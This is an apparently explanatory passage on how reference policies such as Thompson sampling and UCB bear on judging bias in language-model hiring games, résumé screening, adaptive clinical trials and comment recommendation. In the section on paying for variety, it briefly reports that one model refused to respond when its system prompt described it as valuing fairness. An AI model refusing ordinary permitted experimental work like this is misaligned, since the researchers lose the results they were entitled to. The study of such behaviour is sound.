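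The Toma City experiments weren't designed to make this distinction. They compared people who chose freely with people who saw random choices, and any policy that favours successful groups would have predicted the direction of the results. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske don't intend their contextual model as an account of the explicit cognitive mechanism, and note that some participants resembled the simulated learners much more than others did. Gao and Bai conclude that their participants didn't behave as perfect Bayesians.

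The two uses can also become circular. If researchers choose Thompson sampling because it resembles how people explore, and then judge people against it, a close match partly results from that choice. The match would show that the participant explores like other people, who formed inaccurate stereotypes in these experiments.

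## Experiments with language models

Wu and colleagues reported at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that language models playing the hiring game sort equally good groups into different jobs more sharply than people do. The January 2026 version of their study compared the models with people and with random assignment, but not with Thompson sampling or UCB, so it does not show how much of the inequality in the models' allocations an unprejudiced learner would also have produced.

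### The game and its three measures

The models play the hiring game that Bai, Griffiths and Fiske gave to people, with the same four groups, 40 rounds and a success rate of 0.9 for every group in every job. The 20 jobs fall into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as typical examples.

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers, with 30 runs for each combination of model and prompt. They told the models either to give only an answer (the direct prompt) or to write out their reasoning first (the chain-of-thought prompt). The instructions list the jobs on four lines, one per class, and include a remark that jobs may require different kinds of skills. A model that treats all the jobs on one line as similar is therefore using a hint in the instructions.

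The stratification index (SI) measures how strongly the decision-maker channels groups into particular classes. For each group in a run, take the share p of its hires that falls in each class and compute the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. This is 2 bits if the hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they all fall in one. Then

SI = 2 − the average entropy of the groups

and the final score is the average over runs. A group with seven hires in one class and one in each of the others has an entropy of 1.36, so it contributes 0.64. Random assignment scores above 0 because ten or so hires rarely divide evenly among four classes. Even a split of 4, 3, 2 and 1 contributes 0.15.

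SI would be high if two groups both worked only as janitors, although those two groups had the same jobs. Between-group divergence (BGD) catches this by comparing the groups with each other. It takes two groups' shares, p and q, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = entropy of the average of p and q − average of the two entropies

This is 0 if the groups have identical shares and 1 if they have no job class in common. BGD averages it over all pairs of groups. The published scores are probably square roots of this quantity, which the appendix calls a distance. With about ten hires per group, random assignment would give an average divergence of about 0.12, while the published figure is 0.29.

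The group assignment stochasticity index (GASI) compares one group's shares in two different runs in the same way. If Tufas become doctors in every run, GASI is low. If each group gets one class, chosen afresh in each run, GASI is 0.75, because the group gets the same class in both runs a quarter of the time. GASI is also fairly low if the decision-maker spreads every group evenly in every run, so it's only informative alongside SI.

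The SI formula doesn't specify how to average the groups. Wu and colleagues' definition reads like a plain average, but their proof that SI equals the mutual information between group and job class (how much knowing someone's group tells you about their job) weights each group by its number of hires. If an agent hires 37 Tufas, spread over all the classes, and one person from each other group, the plain average gives an SI of 1.50, because a group with a single hire has an entropy of 0. The weighted average gives 0.15. The weighted version barely measures concentration, and an agent that gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would score 0.

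### How strongly the models stratify

| Who assigned the jobs | SI | BGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, chain of thought | 0.89 | |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct prompt | 1.79 | |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.80 |

The frontier models here are the most advanced ones tested from each family. o3's SI of 1.83 means that it gave nearly every group a single class of jobs. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered SI in most of the frontier models, but the reduction was often not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues also let GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash assign people through a software tool, as AI agents do, and the models' SIs were still 1.11 and 1.42, respectively.

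Newer and larger models stratified more than older and smaller ones. With direct prompts, Claude Sonnet 4's SI was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, which puts Haiku at 0.22 or less, about the level of random assignment. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias in single answers, tended to stratify more. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, so they are more likely to choose a group again after it did well in a similar job.

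That explanation makes Haiku's low score ambiguous. A model that ignores results has an SI near that of random assignment, but it would also fail to find the best group when the groups differ. The equal-arms condition can't distinguish fairness from inattention, since every policy earns the same reward.

Press reports from July 2026 describe a later round of models. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest and reports that language models scored 65 percent higher than people on job segregation. The earlier averages of 1.39 and 0.84 give the same percentage. In the results Yildirim (2026) described that month in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, o3 still stratified the most.

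### Do the models start without a preference?

Made-up group names are meant to keep existing prejudices out of the game, and Wu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that they do. The average GASI of the frontier models was 0.52, close to the human figure of 0.47, so groups usually got different jobs in different runs. They also gave the models single vacancies with no history, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs, and computed one SI from all 400 answers. The scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.234, below the random baseline of 0.25, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the models began without any link between groups and jobs.

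But that baseline comes from 40 hires, and chance affects the score much less over 400, where random assignment would score about 0.02. Nearly all the models scored clearly above that, and Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompts scored more than ten times as high. These models either matched particular groups to particular jobs from the start or hardly ever picked some groups, and either would be a label preference.

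GASI also suggests a label preference in Claude Sonnet 4. With direct prompts it scored 0.30, far below the human figure, but its SI of 1.79 shows that it didn't spread the groups evenly, so it must often have given the same groups the same jobs. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs stereotypically associated with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had GASIs between 0.14 and 0.30. The researchers attribute those low values mainly to existing associations, and the same explanation should apply to Claude's 0.30.

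BGD gives a rough check for the other models. If a model has no label preference and gives each group its own class, its GASI should be about three quarters of its BGD. This predicts a GASI of 0.53 for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.57, and 0.60 for o3, which scored 0.48. o3's lower score suggests that some of its pairings of groups and jobs recurred.

The cause may be the order in which the groups are listed rather than their names. Every round of the game lists the applicants in the same order (Tufa, Aima, Reku, Weki), so a habit of matching the first group to the first line of jobs would look the same as a preference for Tufas. Shuffling the order in each run would distinguish these explanations.

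The initial preferences are small compared with the final stratification, so most of the stratification develops during the run. But even a slight initial preference can decide which group gets which jobs. If it leads a model to hire an Aima as its first doctor, that hire succeeds nine times in ten, and the success is evidence for choosing an Aima again.

### What a bandit baseline would decide

People are an imperfect standard for how much an agent should explore. In the original hiring experiment, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske's simulated learner, which used a form of Thompson sampling, concentrated its recommendations more than people did. A language model could therefore stratify more than people while exploring as much as Thompson sampling does. Random assignment is no better as a standard, because it would keep hiring from a group that failed every time.

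An unprejudiced learner could stratify the groups if, for example, it were a Thompson sampler that kept a separate record for each group in each job class. Each class would then have only about ten rounds. Early luck might make Tufas the favourite for jobs like doctor and Wekis the favourite for jobs like janitor, and the groups would end up in different classes. If the sampler keeps only one record per group, it tends to settle on a favourite for the whole city, and that group's hires spread over all the classes. If it keeps separate records for all 20 jobs, each job comes up only about twice, so the sampler has little time to learn.

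All of these samplers start from uniform priors but would produce different amounts of stratification. A researcher comparing o3 with Thompson sampling must first decide which jobs the sampler treats as alike. Separate records for each class seem the closest match to a model that has just read the jobs listed on four lines, although people and language models may also generalise between classes.

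Without such a baseline, the frontier average of 1.39 has at least two possible explanations. The models may have explored too little, as Wu and colleagues believe, or they may have learned about as well as a Thompson sampler would from the same results, in which case the stratification comes from lucky early hires and the 0.9 success rate. The comparison also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. UCB1 with a separate record for each class would usually give every group two or three of the ten jobs in that class, so the models would look heavily stratified compared with UCB1, however stratified Thompson sampling's allocations were.

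### When most hires fail

Wu and colleagues repeated the game with a success rate of 0.1 for every group and job. The models' allocations became less stratified, especially with chain-of-thought prompts. Llama 4 Maverick's SI was 0.31 with chain of thought and 1.23 with direct prompts. The SI was below the random baseline for GPT-4o with direct prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 with chain of thought.

When most picks fail, Thompson sampling also spreads out its hires and can easily divide them more evenly than a random rule does. A model with an SI below the random baseline may just be moving on after each failure, so the drop is not evidence that the models became fairer.

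An even simpler rule produces the same drop. Suppose an agent keeps hiring from one group until somebody fails and then switches to another. In ten jobs of one class, it switches about once if the success rate is 0.9 and about nine times if it is 0.1. As the success rate falls, its allocations would go from very stratified to nearly even without any change in how it explores or what it thinks of the groups.

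The 0.1 condition can still provide evidence of bias, but only from models that don't spread their allocations across groups. Thompson sampling might favour a group for a while after a lucky success, but such successes are rare, and the failures that follow soon lower the group's estimated success rate. Llama 4 Maverick's 1.23 with direct prompts is therefore harder to attribute to learning and luck than a similar score at a success rate of 0.9. The model may have had a label preference, or it may have repeated its earlier answers largely regardless of the results.

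In a more realistic version, Wu and colleagues set each job's success rate to GPT-4o's estimate of the percentage of the population who could succeed in it. The estimates ranged from 6 to 87 percent, with jobs like doctor lowest and jobs like janitor highest. GPT-4o's SI was 0.82 with direct prompts and 0.60 with chain of thought, higher than at a success rate of 0.1 but lower than at 0.9. Thompson sampling with separate records for each class should also have an SI between its values at those two rates, because it would rotate among the groups in the hard jobs and settle on particular groups in the easy ones.

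### When the groups really differ

Settling early does no harm when the groups are equal. To test whether it does harm when they differ, Wu and colleagues made each group best at one class of jobs, with a success rate of 0.9, and gave it rates of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 in the other three. After the game, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at each class of job.

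The models named the best group 26.3 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The figure was 26.2 percent when the game was doubled to 80 rounds and the models were told so. Wu and colleagues conclude that early feedback influenced the models so strongly that they couldn't adapt their exploration to the longer game.

The task is very hard, though. There are 16 combinations of group and job class, so a player who explores evenly sees only two or three hires of each in 40 rounds. Picking the group with the best record would then be right about a third of the time, rising to about 39 percent after 80 rounds, with five hires of each combination. A score of 26.3 percent in the short game is therefore not far below what exploring evenly could achieve. The lack of any improvement in the longer game is better evidence of poor exploration.

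Such thorough exploration would do little to help a player who wants points. Random assignment succeeds 82.5 percent of the time in this game, while always choosing the best group succeeds 90 percent of the time. That is a difference of three points over 40 rounds, and no player can gain all three because finding the best groups takes most of the game. Running a Thompson sampler on this task would show how well a good learner can identify the best groups while also trying to score points.

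### More information about the applicants

Wu and colleagues also tried two settings without points. In one, the model resettles refugees from four small peoples, the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, in Canadian cities. In the other, it assigns conscripts to military camps identified only by number. The average SI was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts, so stratification doesn't depend on job stereotypes or on a game with points.

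In the refugee setting, Wu and colleagues then added details about each applicant, drawn at random in every round. Age lowered SI by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59, and both together by 0.70. Most models came close to the random baseline, although Gemini and Claude stayed around 0.7. Wu and colleagues expected less relevant details to help less, and on the whole they did. Hair colour lowered SI by 0.25, tattoo shape by 0.44, and both together by 0.42. But tattoo shape lowered SI about as much as age did, so relevance can't fully explain the reductions.

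These reductions apply only to stratification by ethnic group. After a college graduate did well in Toronto, a model might start sending other graduates there. Its choices would look nearly random by ethnic group even as it sorted people by education, because the two traits are independent in this experiment. Wu and colleagues report no SI for age or education, so the models may still have overgeneralised, but from a different trait.

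### Paying for variety

Telling a model to be fair helped less than rewarding it for variety. Wu and colleagues added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, described the city as one that values diversity, and stated in the system prompt that the assistant values equality and fairness. Each change sometimes reduced stratification, but not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to respond when the system prompt included the statement about its values.

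The fourth change was a bonus of

1 / (1 + earlier hires from that group in that class of jobs)

on top of the point for a good fit. The first Tufa in a class earns a bonus of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓. The instructions didn't give the formula, but they said that the mayor would pay for variety and that the bonus would shrink with repeated hires. Almost all the models then had lower SIs than both random assignment and people who had the same incentive. Gemini remained biased.

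The bonus changes which allocation earns the most. If each class has ten jobs, sharing them as evenly as possible earns about 26.7 bonus points over the run, while giving every class to a single group earns 11.7. That 15-point difference is large compared with the 36 points a player can expect from good fits. An agent that takes the bonus into account will rotate the groups even if it isn't trying to learn how good they are. So the result shows that the models respond to a clear incentive, but not that they became better at exploring under uncertainty.

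A fair comparison with Thompson sampling would need to include the same bonus in the algorithm's reward. Ordinary Thompson sampling ignores the bonus and optimises only for good fits, so it would look more biased than a model that was doing what the mayor paid for.

Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus reduced the number of successful hires in a version where each group really was best suited to a different class of job. They note that an employer who doesn't know whether the groups differ can't easily tell when to use the bonus.

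### Language models against the algorithms on reward

The idea that language models explore too little came from simpler bandit tasks, where researchers did use Thompson sampling and UCB as baselines. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The only setup that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting and a summary of each arm's results instead of the raw history. In most of the others, the model often abandoned the best arm early and never returned to it. Some setups instead failed by continuing to choose all the arms about equally.

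Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found similar behaviour in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The models tended to stick with the best arm they had seen and leave others untried. The smallest model also copied whichever action appeared most often in the history, even when it gave low rewards. Training the models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more.

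Wu and colleagues cite both papers for the claim that language models fixate on the first option that succeeds. By contrast, after a first success Thompson sampling usually tries another group, and UCB1 always does. This difference supports Wu and colleagues' view that too little exploration causes the stratification, but only indirectly, because the evidence comes from other tasks and mostly from weaker models.

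Copying the most frequent action matters particularly for judging bias because it would turn an early lead in hires into a lasting one, even if those hires had failed. A Thompson sampler with a uniform prior becomes less likely to choose a group after its hires fail. A researcher could therefore check for this fault by seeing whether a model returns to groups with many hires and poor results.

Later studies compare models with both algorithms, but they choose settings suited to comparing how much reward each earns. In its tasks with three and five arms, *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gave each language model a list of every earlier pick and its result. Of the priors tried for Thompson sampling, the uniform prior performed best. The researchers tuned the constant that controls UCB1's bonus to 0.25. Telling the models how many rounds there were, or encouraging them to explore efficiently,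 didn't improve their performance.

This tuned version of UCB1 is a poor baseline for even treatment. If its constant multiplies the square root, as in the usual notation, the bonus is at most a quarter of the original. In the earlier example where Tufa fails once and the other groups always succeed, Tufa's score would stay below 0.7 for all 40 rounds, so UCB1 would never try it again. Kalvit and Zeevi's proof that equal arms get equal shares also doesn't cover a bonus this small. Tuning UCB1 for higher reward can therefore remove the even treatment that a researcher might have chosen it for.

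*DORA Explorer* (2026) also compares language models with UCB, Thompson sampling and greedy rules. It calls UCB and Thompson sampling upper-bound references because of their performance guarantees. Both are strong baselines for reward, but the optimal policy for a game of known length can earn more. In the equal-arms condition, every policy has the same expected reward, so the label has no meaning and a reward score can't show how a model divided its choices.

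*DORA Explorer* notes that the algorithms pick an arm directly, while a language model has to name it in text and sometimes gives an invalid answer. This difference could also affect allocations. If the program replaces invalid answers with the first group on the list, it adds a label preference that neither the model nor the reference policy had.

Raising a model's temperature makes its answers more random by flattening its probabilities for the next word, but it doesn't turn the model into a Thompson sampler. Wu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 with direct prompts and found no significant change in SI for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen 2.5 72B's SI fell significantly, but only to 0.91. With chain-of-thought prompts, the models produced gibberish after seven to ten rounds.

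A rough calculation shows why raising the temperature can have so little effect. If a model's odds of choosing Tufa over Weki are 999 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are still about 100 to 1 at 1.5. A higher temperature also doesn't favour groups with short records, as Thompson sampling does, unless the model's own probabilities already favour them. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds that exploration through language alone can be sensitive to temperature, and becomes unstable when rewards are noisy or there are many arms.

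Comparisons between language models and people need equally careful matching. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang et al.) adapted the instructions from earlier human experiments, including Gershman's two-armed task, to give both groups comparable information. The wording matters because language models also respond to the names of the options, as *Semantic Bandits* found.

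Another approach is to let an algorithm do the exploring. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) introduced LLMP-UCB, which puts the same question to a language model several times, measures uncertainty by the spread of the answers, and then chooses with a UCB rule. In a hiring system built this way, the rule would add a bonus for groups on which the model's answers vary. But if the model consistently predicts that Wekis make bad doctors, the bonus will be small, and the system may never hire a Weki doctor who could prove the prediction wrong.

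## Evidence from hiring, medicine and online services

Employers seldom find out whether the people they rejected would have done well. In a laboratory game, the researcher sets each group's success rate and can check whether a lopsided allocation was justified. Nobody knows the true rates for real applicants or treatments, but data from real decisions can still show whom each policy would pick and what losses its choices would cause.

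### Choosing whom to interview

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) asked what would happen if a UCB rule chose which job applicants got an interview. They used 88,666 applications sent between 2016 and 2019 for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at one of the 500 largest US companies. The company's screeners rejected about 95 percent of applicants after reading their online submissions. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but less than 5 percent of hires.

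Li and colleagues compared the screeners with two algorithms. Both use an applicant's education, work history, demographic details and the type of job to predict the chance that the company would hire the applicant after an interview. The researchers trained them on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had each pick as many people from the 39,947 later applicants as the screeners had. After every 100 applicants, they retrained each algorithm on the results of its own picks.

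One algorithm simply picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance. This is greedy choice applied to résumés, since it learns from the people it picks but never picks anyone in order to learn. Many companies train such a model once and never update it, so the version in the study learns more than usual. The UCB algorithm adds a bonus to the same kind of prediction:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

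Here x is the list of the applicant's characteristics, x̄ is their average, and V measures how much the characteristics vary in the algorithm's data and grows as data accumulate. Applicants get a larger bonus when their characteristics are rare in the data, whether in race, ethnicity, degree or work history.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic | White | Women | Estimated hire rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
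| Everyone who applied | 13% | 29% | 33% | |
| Screeners | 9.4% | 34% | 34% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 40% | 41% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 33% | 38% | 27% |

The screeners look biased in opposite directions depending on which algorithm is the reference, though neither comparison establishes prejudice. They gave Black and Hispanic applicants more than twice the share of interviews that the prediction-only algorithm did, but less than half the share that UCB did.

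UCB also treated the groups unevenly here, picking Black and Hispanic applicants at nearly twice their share of the pool. In the hiring games, every group starts with no record and so gets the same bonus, but here the algorithm started with data from the company's earlier interviews, which included few Black or Hispanic people. Their bonuses were only slightly larger on average, but with room for about 6 percent of applicants, a small addition can move many people above the cutoff.

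Demographic results also depend on which characteristics the programmer records. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24 to 14 percent and the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian had lowered an applicant's exploration bonus. Without that information, Asian applicants' education and work histories made them look more unusual.

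### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The hire rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms picked. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in three ways.

They began with the people the company had interviewed, whose results they knew. They used a model of the screeners' preferences in place of the screeners themselves. Where this model and the prediction-only algorithm ranked applicants differently, the company had hired 5 to 8 percent of the people the screener model ranked higher and 17 to 20 percent of those the algorithm ranked higher. UCB also did much better than the screener model. However, this comparison does not count any benefit from screeners rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview stage.

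The hire rates in the table are weighted. If screeners interview one in 20 applicants with a certain kind of résumé, each interviewed applicant's result counts 20 times. This works only if the interviewed applicants are no better than the rejected ones with the same recorded characteristics. Screeners saw slightly more than the researchers' data contained, such as a university's name where the data had only its rank.

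The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others. This let the researchers check whether screeners used such details well. Applicants passed by strict screeners were no more successful at interview than those passed by lenient ones, which suggests that screeners couldn't spot talent that the data missed. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener, those with high UCB scores were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This is the most convincing evidence for the UCB rule, though it covers only borderline cases.

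The estimate of 24.3 percent may be higher than UCB would produce in live use. The algorithms could learn only from those of their picks whom the company had interviewed. In Li and colleagues' example, UCB picks 50 theatre majors but gets results for only five. Its estimate for theatre majors therefore stays more uncertain, and their bonuses stay larger, than if it had all 50 results. The Black and Hispanic share didn't fall noticeably over the 16 months. Li and colleagues infer that these applicants did well enough to keep being picked, but slow learning could also explain it.

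They also simulated a larger change, in which Black applicants improved until the company would hire every one it interviewed. UCB learned this much sooner than the prediction-only algorithm, which rarely picked Black applicants and so collected little data on the change. In simulations where minority applicants got worse, UCB sharply reduced the number it picked.

The study gives good evidence that the company could have interviewed more Black and Hispanic people without lowering its hire rate. It can't show what share of interviews an unprejudiced screener would have given them, because nobody knows how good the whole applicant pool was. Hiring also reflects the company's judgement of quality, which may be biased. Job performance would be a better measure, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings.

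### Adaptive clinical trials

In an ordinary clinical trial, each patient has the same chance of getting either treatment from start to finish. A response-adaptive trial shifts the chances towards the treatment that has done better so far, as Thompson originally proposed.

Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, argues that treating patients well during a trial matters as much as treating them well afterwards. With 100 patients and two treatments with uniform priors on their cure rates, the best possible policy cures 64.9 patients on average, compared with 50 if treatments are assigned by coin flip. Berry thinks the case is strongest for rare diseases, where there may be few later patients to benefit from a more informative trial.

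Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, simulated trials of 200 patients and concluded that keeping the chances of assignment to each treatment fixed is preferable, both scientifically and ethically. Among other objections, they noted that an adaptive trial can assign many more patients to the worse treatment. Their earlier paper, *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2014), reports figures for two treatments with success rates of 25 and 35 percent. Thompson sampling put an average of 66 more patients on the better treatment. But in 14 percent of trials it put over 20 more on the worse one, and in the most extreme 2.5 percent it put at least 164 more on the worse one.

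Trial designers often damp the rule to reduce this risk. If q is the current probability that treatment B is better, the next patient gets B with probability

q^c / (q^c + (1 − q)^c)

Setting c to 1 gives Thompson sampling, and setting it to 0 assigns patients by coin flip. Another precaution is to give the first 20 patients an equal chance of each treatment before applying the rule.

| Rule | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Trials with over 20 extra on the worse | The same, after an equal start |
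|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling (c = 1) | 66 | 13.8% | 8.4% |
| c = ½ | 37 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| c rises from 0 to ½ during the trial | 21 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Equal numbers in every block of eight patients | 0 | 0% | |

Thall and colleagues also simulated a trial in which later patients were healthier, raising both treatments' success rates by 20 percentage points. When the two treatments were equally good, this change doubled the rate at which Thompson sampling wrongly declared a winner, from 18 to 36 percent. A treatment that leads early gets most of the later, healthier patients, so its record improves for reasons unrelated to the treatment. A recruiter whose applicants improve over the years could overrate a favoured group in the same way.

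### The defenders' replies

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, note that critics' simulations found a risk of a large imbalance in the wrong direction as high as 43 percent in some scenarios. They reran the case of 25 against 35 percent without early stopping and also got about 14 percent for Thompson sampling. But flipping a fair coin for each patient produces such an imbalance in about 7 percent of trials. The critics got zero because they balanced the numbers in every block of eight patients. Several other adaptive rules kept the risk at 1 percent or less.

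The risk also depends on how much the treatments' success rates differ. When the rates are 25 and 45 percent, Thompson sampling is much less likely than assignment by coin flip to give the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one. Thompson sampling produces this imbalance most often when the success rates are close, and Robertson and colleagues point out that this is also when it harms patients least.

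That is a good reply in medicine, but not in hiring. Nobody is wronged when a drug gets few patients, but when the arms are groups of applicants, the neglected group loses jobs however small the difference between the groups. In the simulations, Thompson sampling with no preference between two groups also clearly favours the worse one in about one run in seven when their success rates differ by ten percentage points. Learning could therefore explain why a recruiter's choices clearly favour the worse group, so this pattern is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems.

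Another reply, written by Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu to a 2011 critique by Korn and Freidlin, was first published in *A historical note* (2026). It objects that the critics tested one adaptive rule and drew conclusions about all of them. Zhu and colleagues compared designs, each large enough to detect a real difference in 80 percent of trials. For success rates of 20 and 35 percent, equal allocation needed 219 patients and had 159 treatment failures on average. A damped Thompson rule needed 218 patients and had 152 failures, and a rule by Hu and Zhang, which steers allocation towards a calculated split, needed 210 and had 150. The reductions are modest, but they show that a trial can favour the better treatment without losing its ability to detect a difference.

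When both treatments are equally good, the contrast between Thompson sampling and UCB can reverse, with UCB's allocations varying more. Smith and Villar (2018), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, simulated trials of 116 patients with a continuous outcome. The share of patients on one treatment had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points under their Thompson rule and 24 under their UCB rule. A flat distribution would give 29, so their Thompson rule was probably a damped version. The outcomes also varied at least twice as much as success-or-failure outcomes can, so chance matters more relative to a bonus like UCB1's. With this much noise, UCB1's bonus would give a standard deviation of about 23 points. We therefore shouldn't expect UCB1's nearly even allocations in the hiring games to carry over to tasks with much noisier results.

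Most of this evidence comes from simulations, where the researchers know the true success rates. A real trial from the 1980s shows how hard it is to interpret an uneven allocation without knowing those rates. It tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on critically ill babies. The trial assigned treatments by drawing from an urn whose contents changed after each result. All 11 babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died. Robertson and colleagues describe the interpretation as highly controversial, and the imbalance helped to motivate a second trial with fixed assignment probabilities. Giving ECMO to 11 of the 12 babies may well have been justified, but the single baby in the comparison group provided very little evidence either way.

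### Guaranteeing every option a chance

A simple protection against such an outcome is to keep each option's chance of being chosen from getting too close to zero. Wathen and Thall (2017), in *A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials*, tested this in simulated trials of five treatments, including a control, with up to 250 patients. One treatment had a success rate of 40 percent, and the other four had a rate of 20 percent. Every trial assigned the first 50 patients to the five treatments with equal probability.

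With ordinary Thompson sampling after that, 44 percent of trials selected the best treatment at the end, compared with 66 percent under equal chances, partly because too few patients received the control for a good comparison with the other treatments. Keeping each treatment's chances between roughly 10 and 90 percent raised the share to 67 percent and gave the best treatment to 127 patients on average, compared with 70 under equal chances.

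The limits evened out patient numbers much less when all five treatments were equally good. In the middle 95 percent of trials, a given experimental treatment got between 10 and 124 patients, compared with 10 to 135 without the limits. When patients had an equal chance of getting each treatment, the range was 10 to 82, which is also wide because the trials could drop a treatment early.

Caria and colleagues used a related method, tempered Thompson sampling, in a field experiment on job assistance in Jordan. It mixes Thompson sampling with random assignment:

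chance of an option = (1 − γ) × its chance under Thompson sampling + γ / K

K is the number of options, and the researcher chooses γ between 0 and 1. With four options and γ = 0.2, each option's chance of being picked in any round is between 5 and 85 percent. This guarantees each option a chance in every round, but not a minimum number of picks, as a quota would.

The guaranteed chance also slowly reduces an early lead. In the urn case, where every pick succeeds, if Tufa received seven of the first ten picks, its average chance of being picked stayed at 57 percent from then on. If the tempered rule with γ = 0.2 applies from the eleventh pick, that average falls to 46 percent by the fortieth pick and 36 percent by the thousandth. Tempering therefore has a fairly small effect in a 40-round game but a large one over a long run.

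It also makes the results easier to analyse. When an option has a 5 percent chance of being assigned, each person who receives it counts as 20 people in the estimate, as in the résumé study. If the chance could fall to 0.1 percent, one person would count as 1,000, and a single lucky result could distort the estimate.

Caria and colleagues studied whether matching the type of help to the person improved employment among Syrian refugees. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) reanalysed the data in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, without assuming a single best way to match help to people. That assumption fails if, for example, some people do equally well with any programme or none. The new estimates of the benefit were generally more conservative, but they confirmed that personalised help improved employment.

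This design can show how well the programmes worked, because the researchers knew every participant's chance of receiving each one. The résumé study had to estimate the corresponding chances from the screeners' behaviour. But the arms in Jordan were programmes, so the experiment measured how well each kind of help suited different people and did not test whether an employer would have been right to favour one group over another.

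### A live test of different priors

Research on bias usually starts Thompson sampling from a uniform prior. In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared that prior with two more informative ones on NAVER WEBTOON, a South Korean online comics service that shows readers' comments to help others find comics they might like. Each comment is an arm, a click counts as a success, and each visitor sees the ten comments with the highest draws. The algorithm keeps separate records for eight combinations of gender and age.

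For the informative priors, GPT-4.1 estimated each comment's general appeal from its text. The gender prior adjusted this estimate for how much the comment might appeal to men or women. The content prior raised it for comments that conveyed what was distinctive about the comic. Both gave the model's estimate as much weight as 40 showings, more than three times the 12 that the median comment got in a week.

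The service randomly assigned about 595,000 users to each prior. These are the results for four weeks in March and April 2026:

| Prior | Click rate | Change from uniform | Clicks that led to reading | Change from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.82% | | 41.1% | |
| Gender | 1.85% | +1.5%, not significant | 41.6% | +1.2%, not significant |
| Content | 1.72% | −5.7%, p < 0.001 | 41.7% | +1.4%, not significant |

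The content prior reduced clicks, which was the only significant overall difference. Lee and Kang suggest that more specific comments attract fewer people, but that a larger proportion of them go on to read. The reading figures differ in that direction, but the difference narrowly misses significance (p = 0.054).

The informative priors did better for comments with little feedback. Among comments with 10 to 49 earlier showings, the gender prior raised clicks by 9.5 percent and the content prior by 7.8 percent, and both increases were significant. Neither difference was significant for comments with fewer than ten showings. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall ones because the priors affect how many showings a comment gets, and therefore which category it falls into.

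The gender prior's effects were also uneven. It raised clicks by 13.8 percent among boys aged 17 and under but had no significant effect on clicks in any female age group, a difference that an average over all users would not show.

The real click rate is under 2 percent, far below the uniform prior's mean of one half, so the algorithm keeps moving on to new comments. It likewise keeps switching between groups when most picks fail. Lee and Kang found that with both informative priors, the algorithm showed fewer different comments, with showings more concentrated.

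The test doesn't show how much of that concentration came from what GPT-4.1 inferred about the comments, because the informative priors also carried much more weight than the uniform prior and usually started from lower expectations. A fourth version, with an equally strong prior that was the same for every comment, would have separated these effects. The click rates also don't show whether the comments that lost showings deserved to lose them, since the algorithm collected less evidence about those it showed less often.

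## Choosing the reference and reading a gap from it

A researcher who runs the task and knows that the groups are equal can work out how surprising an allocation would be under each reference policy. Suppose every pick in a run succeeds and one of the four groups gets 21 of the 40 picks. By the urn argument, some group gets at least that many in about half of Thompson sampling's runs, so the run looks ordinary by that reference. It looks very suspicious compared with random assignment, which produces such a run less than once in a thousand times, or with UCB1, which never does.

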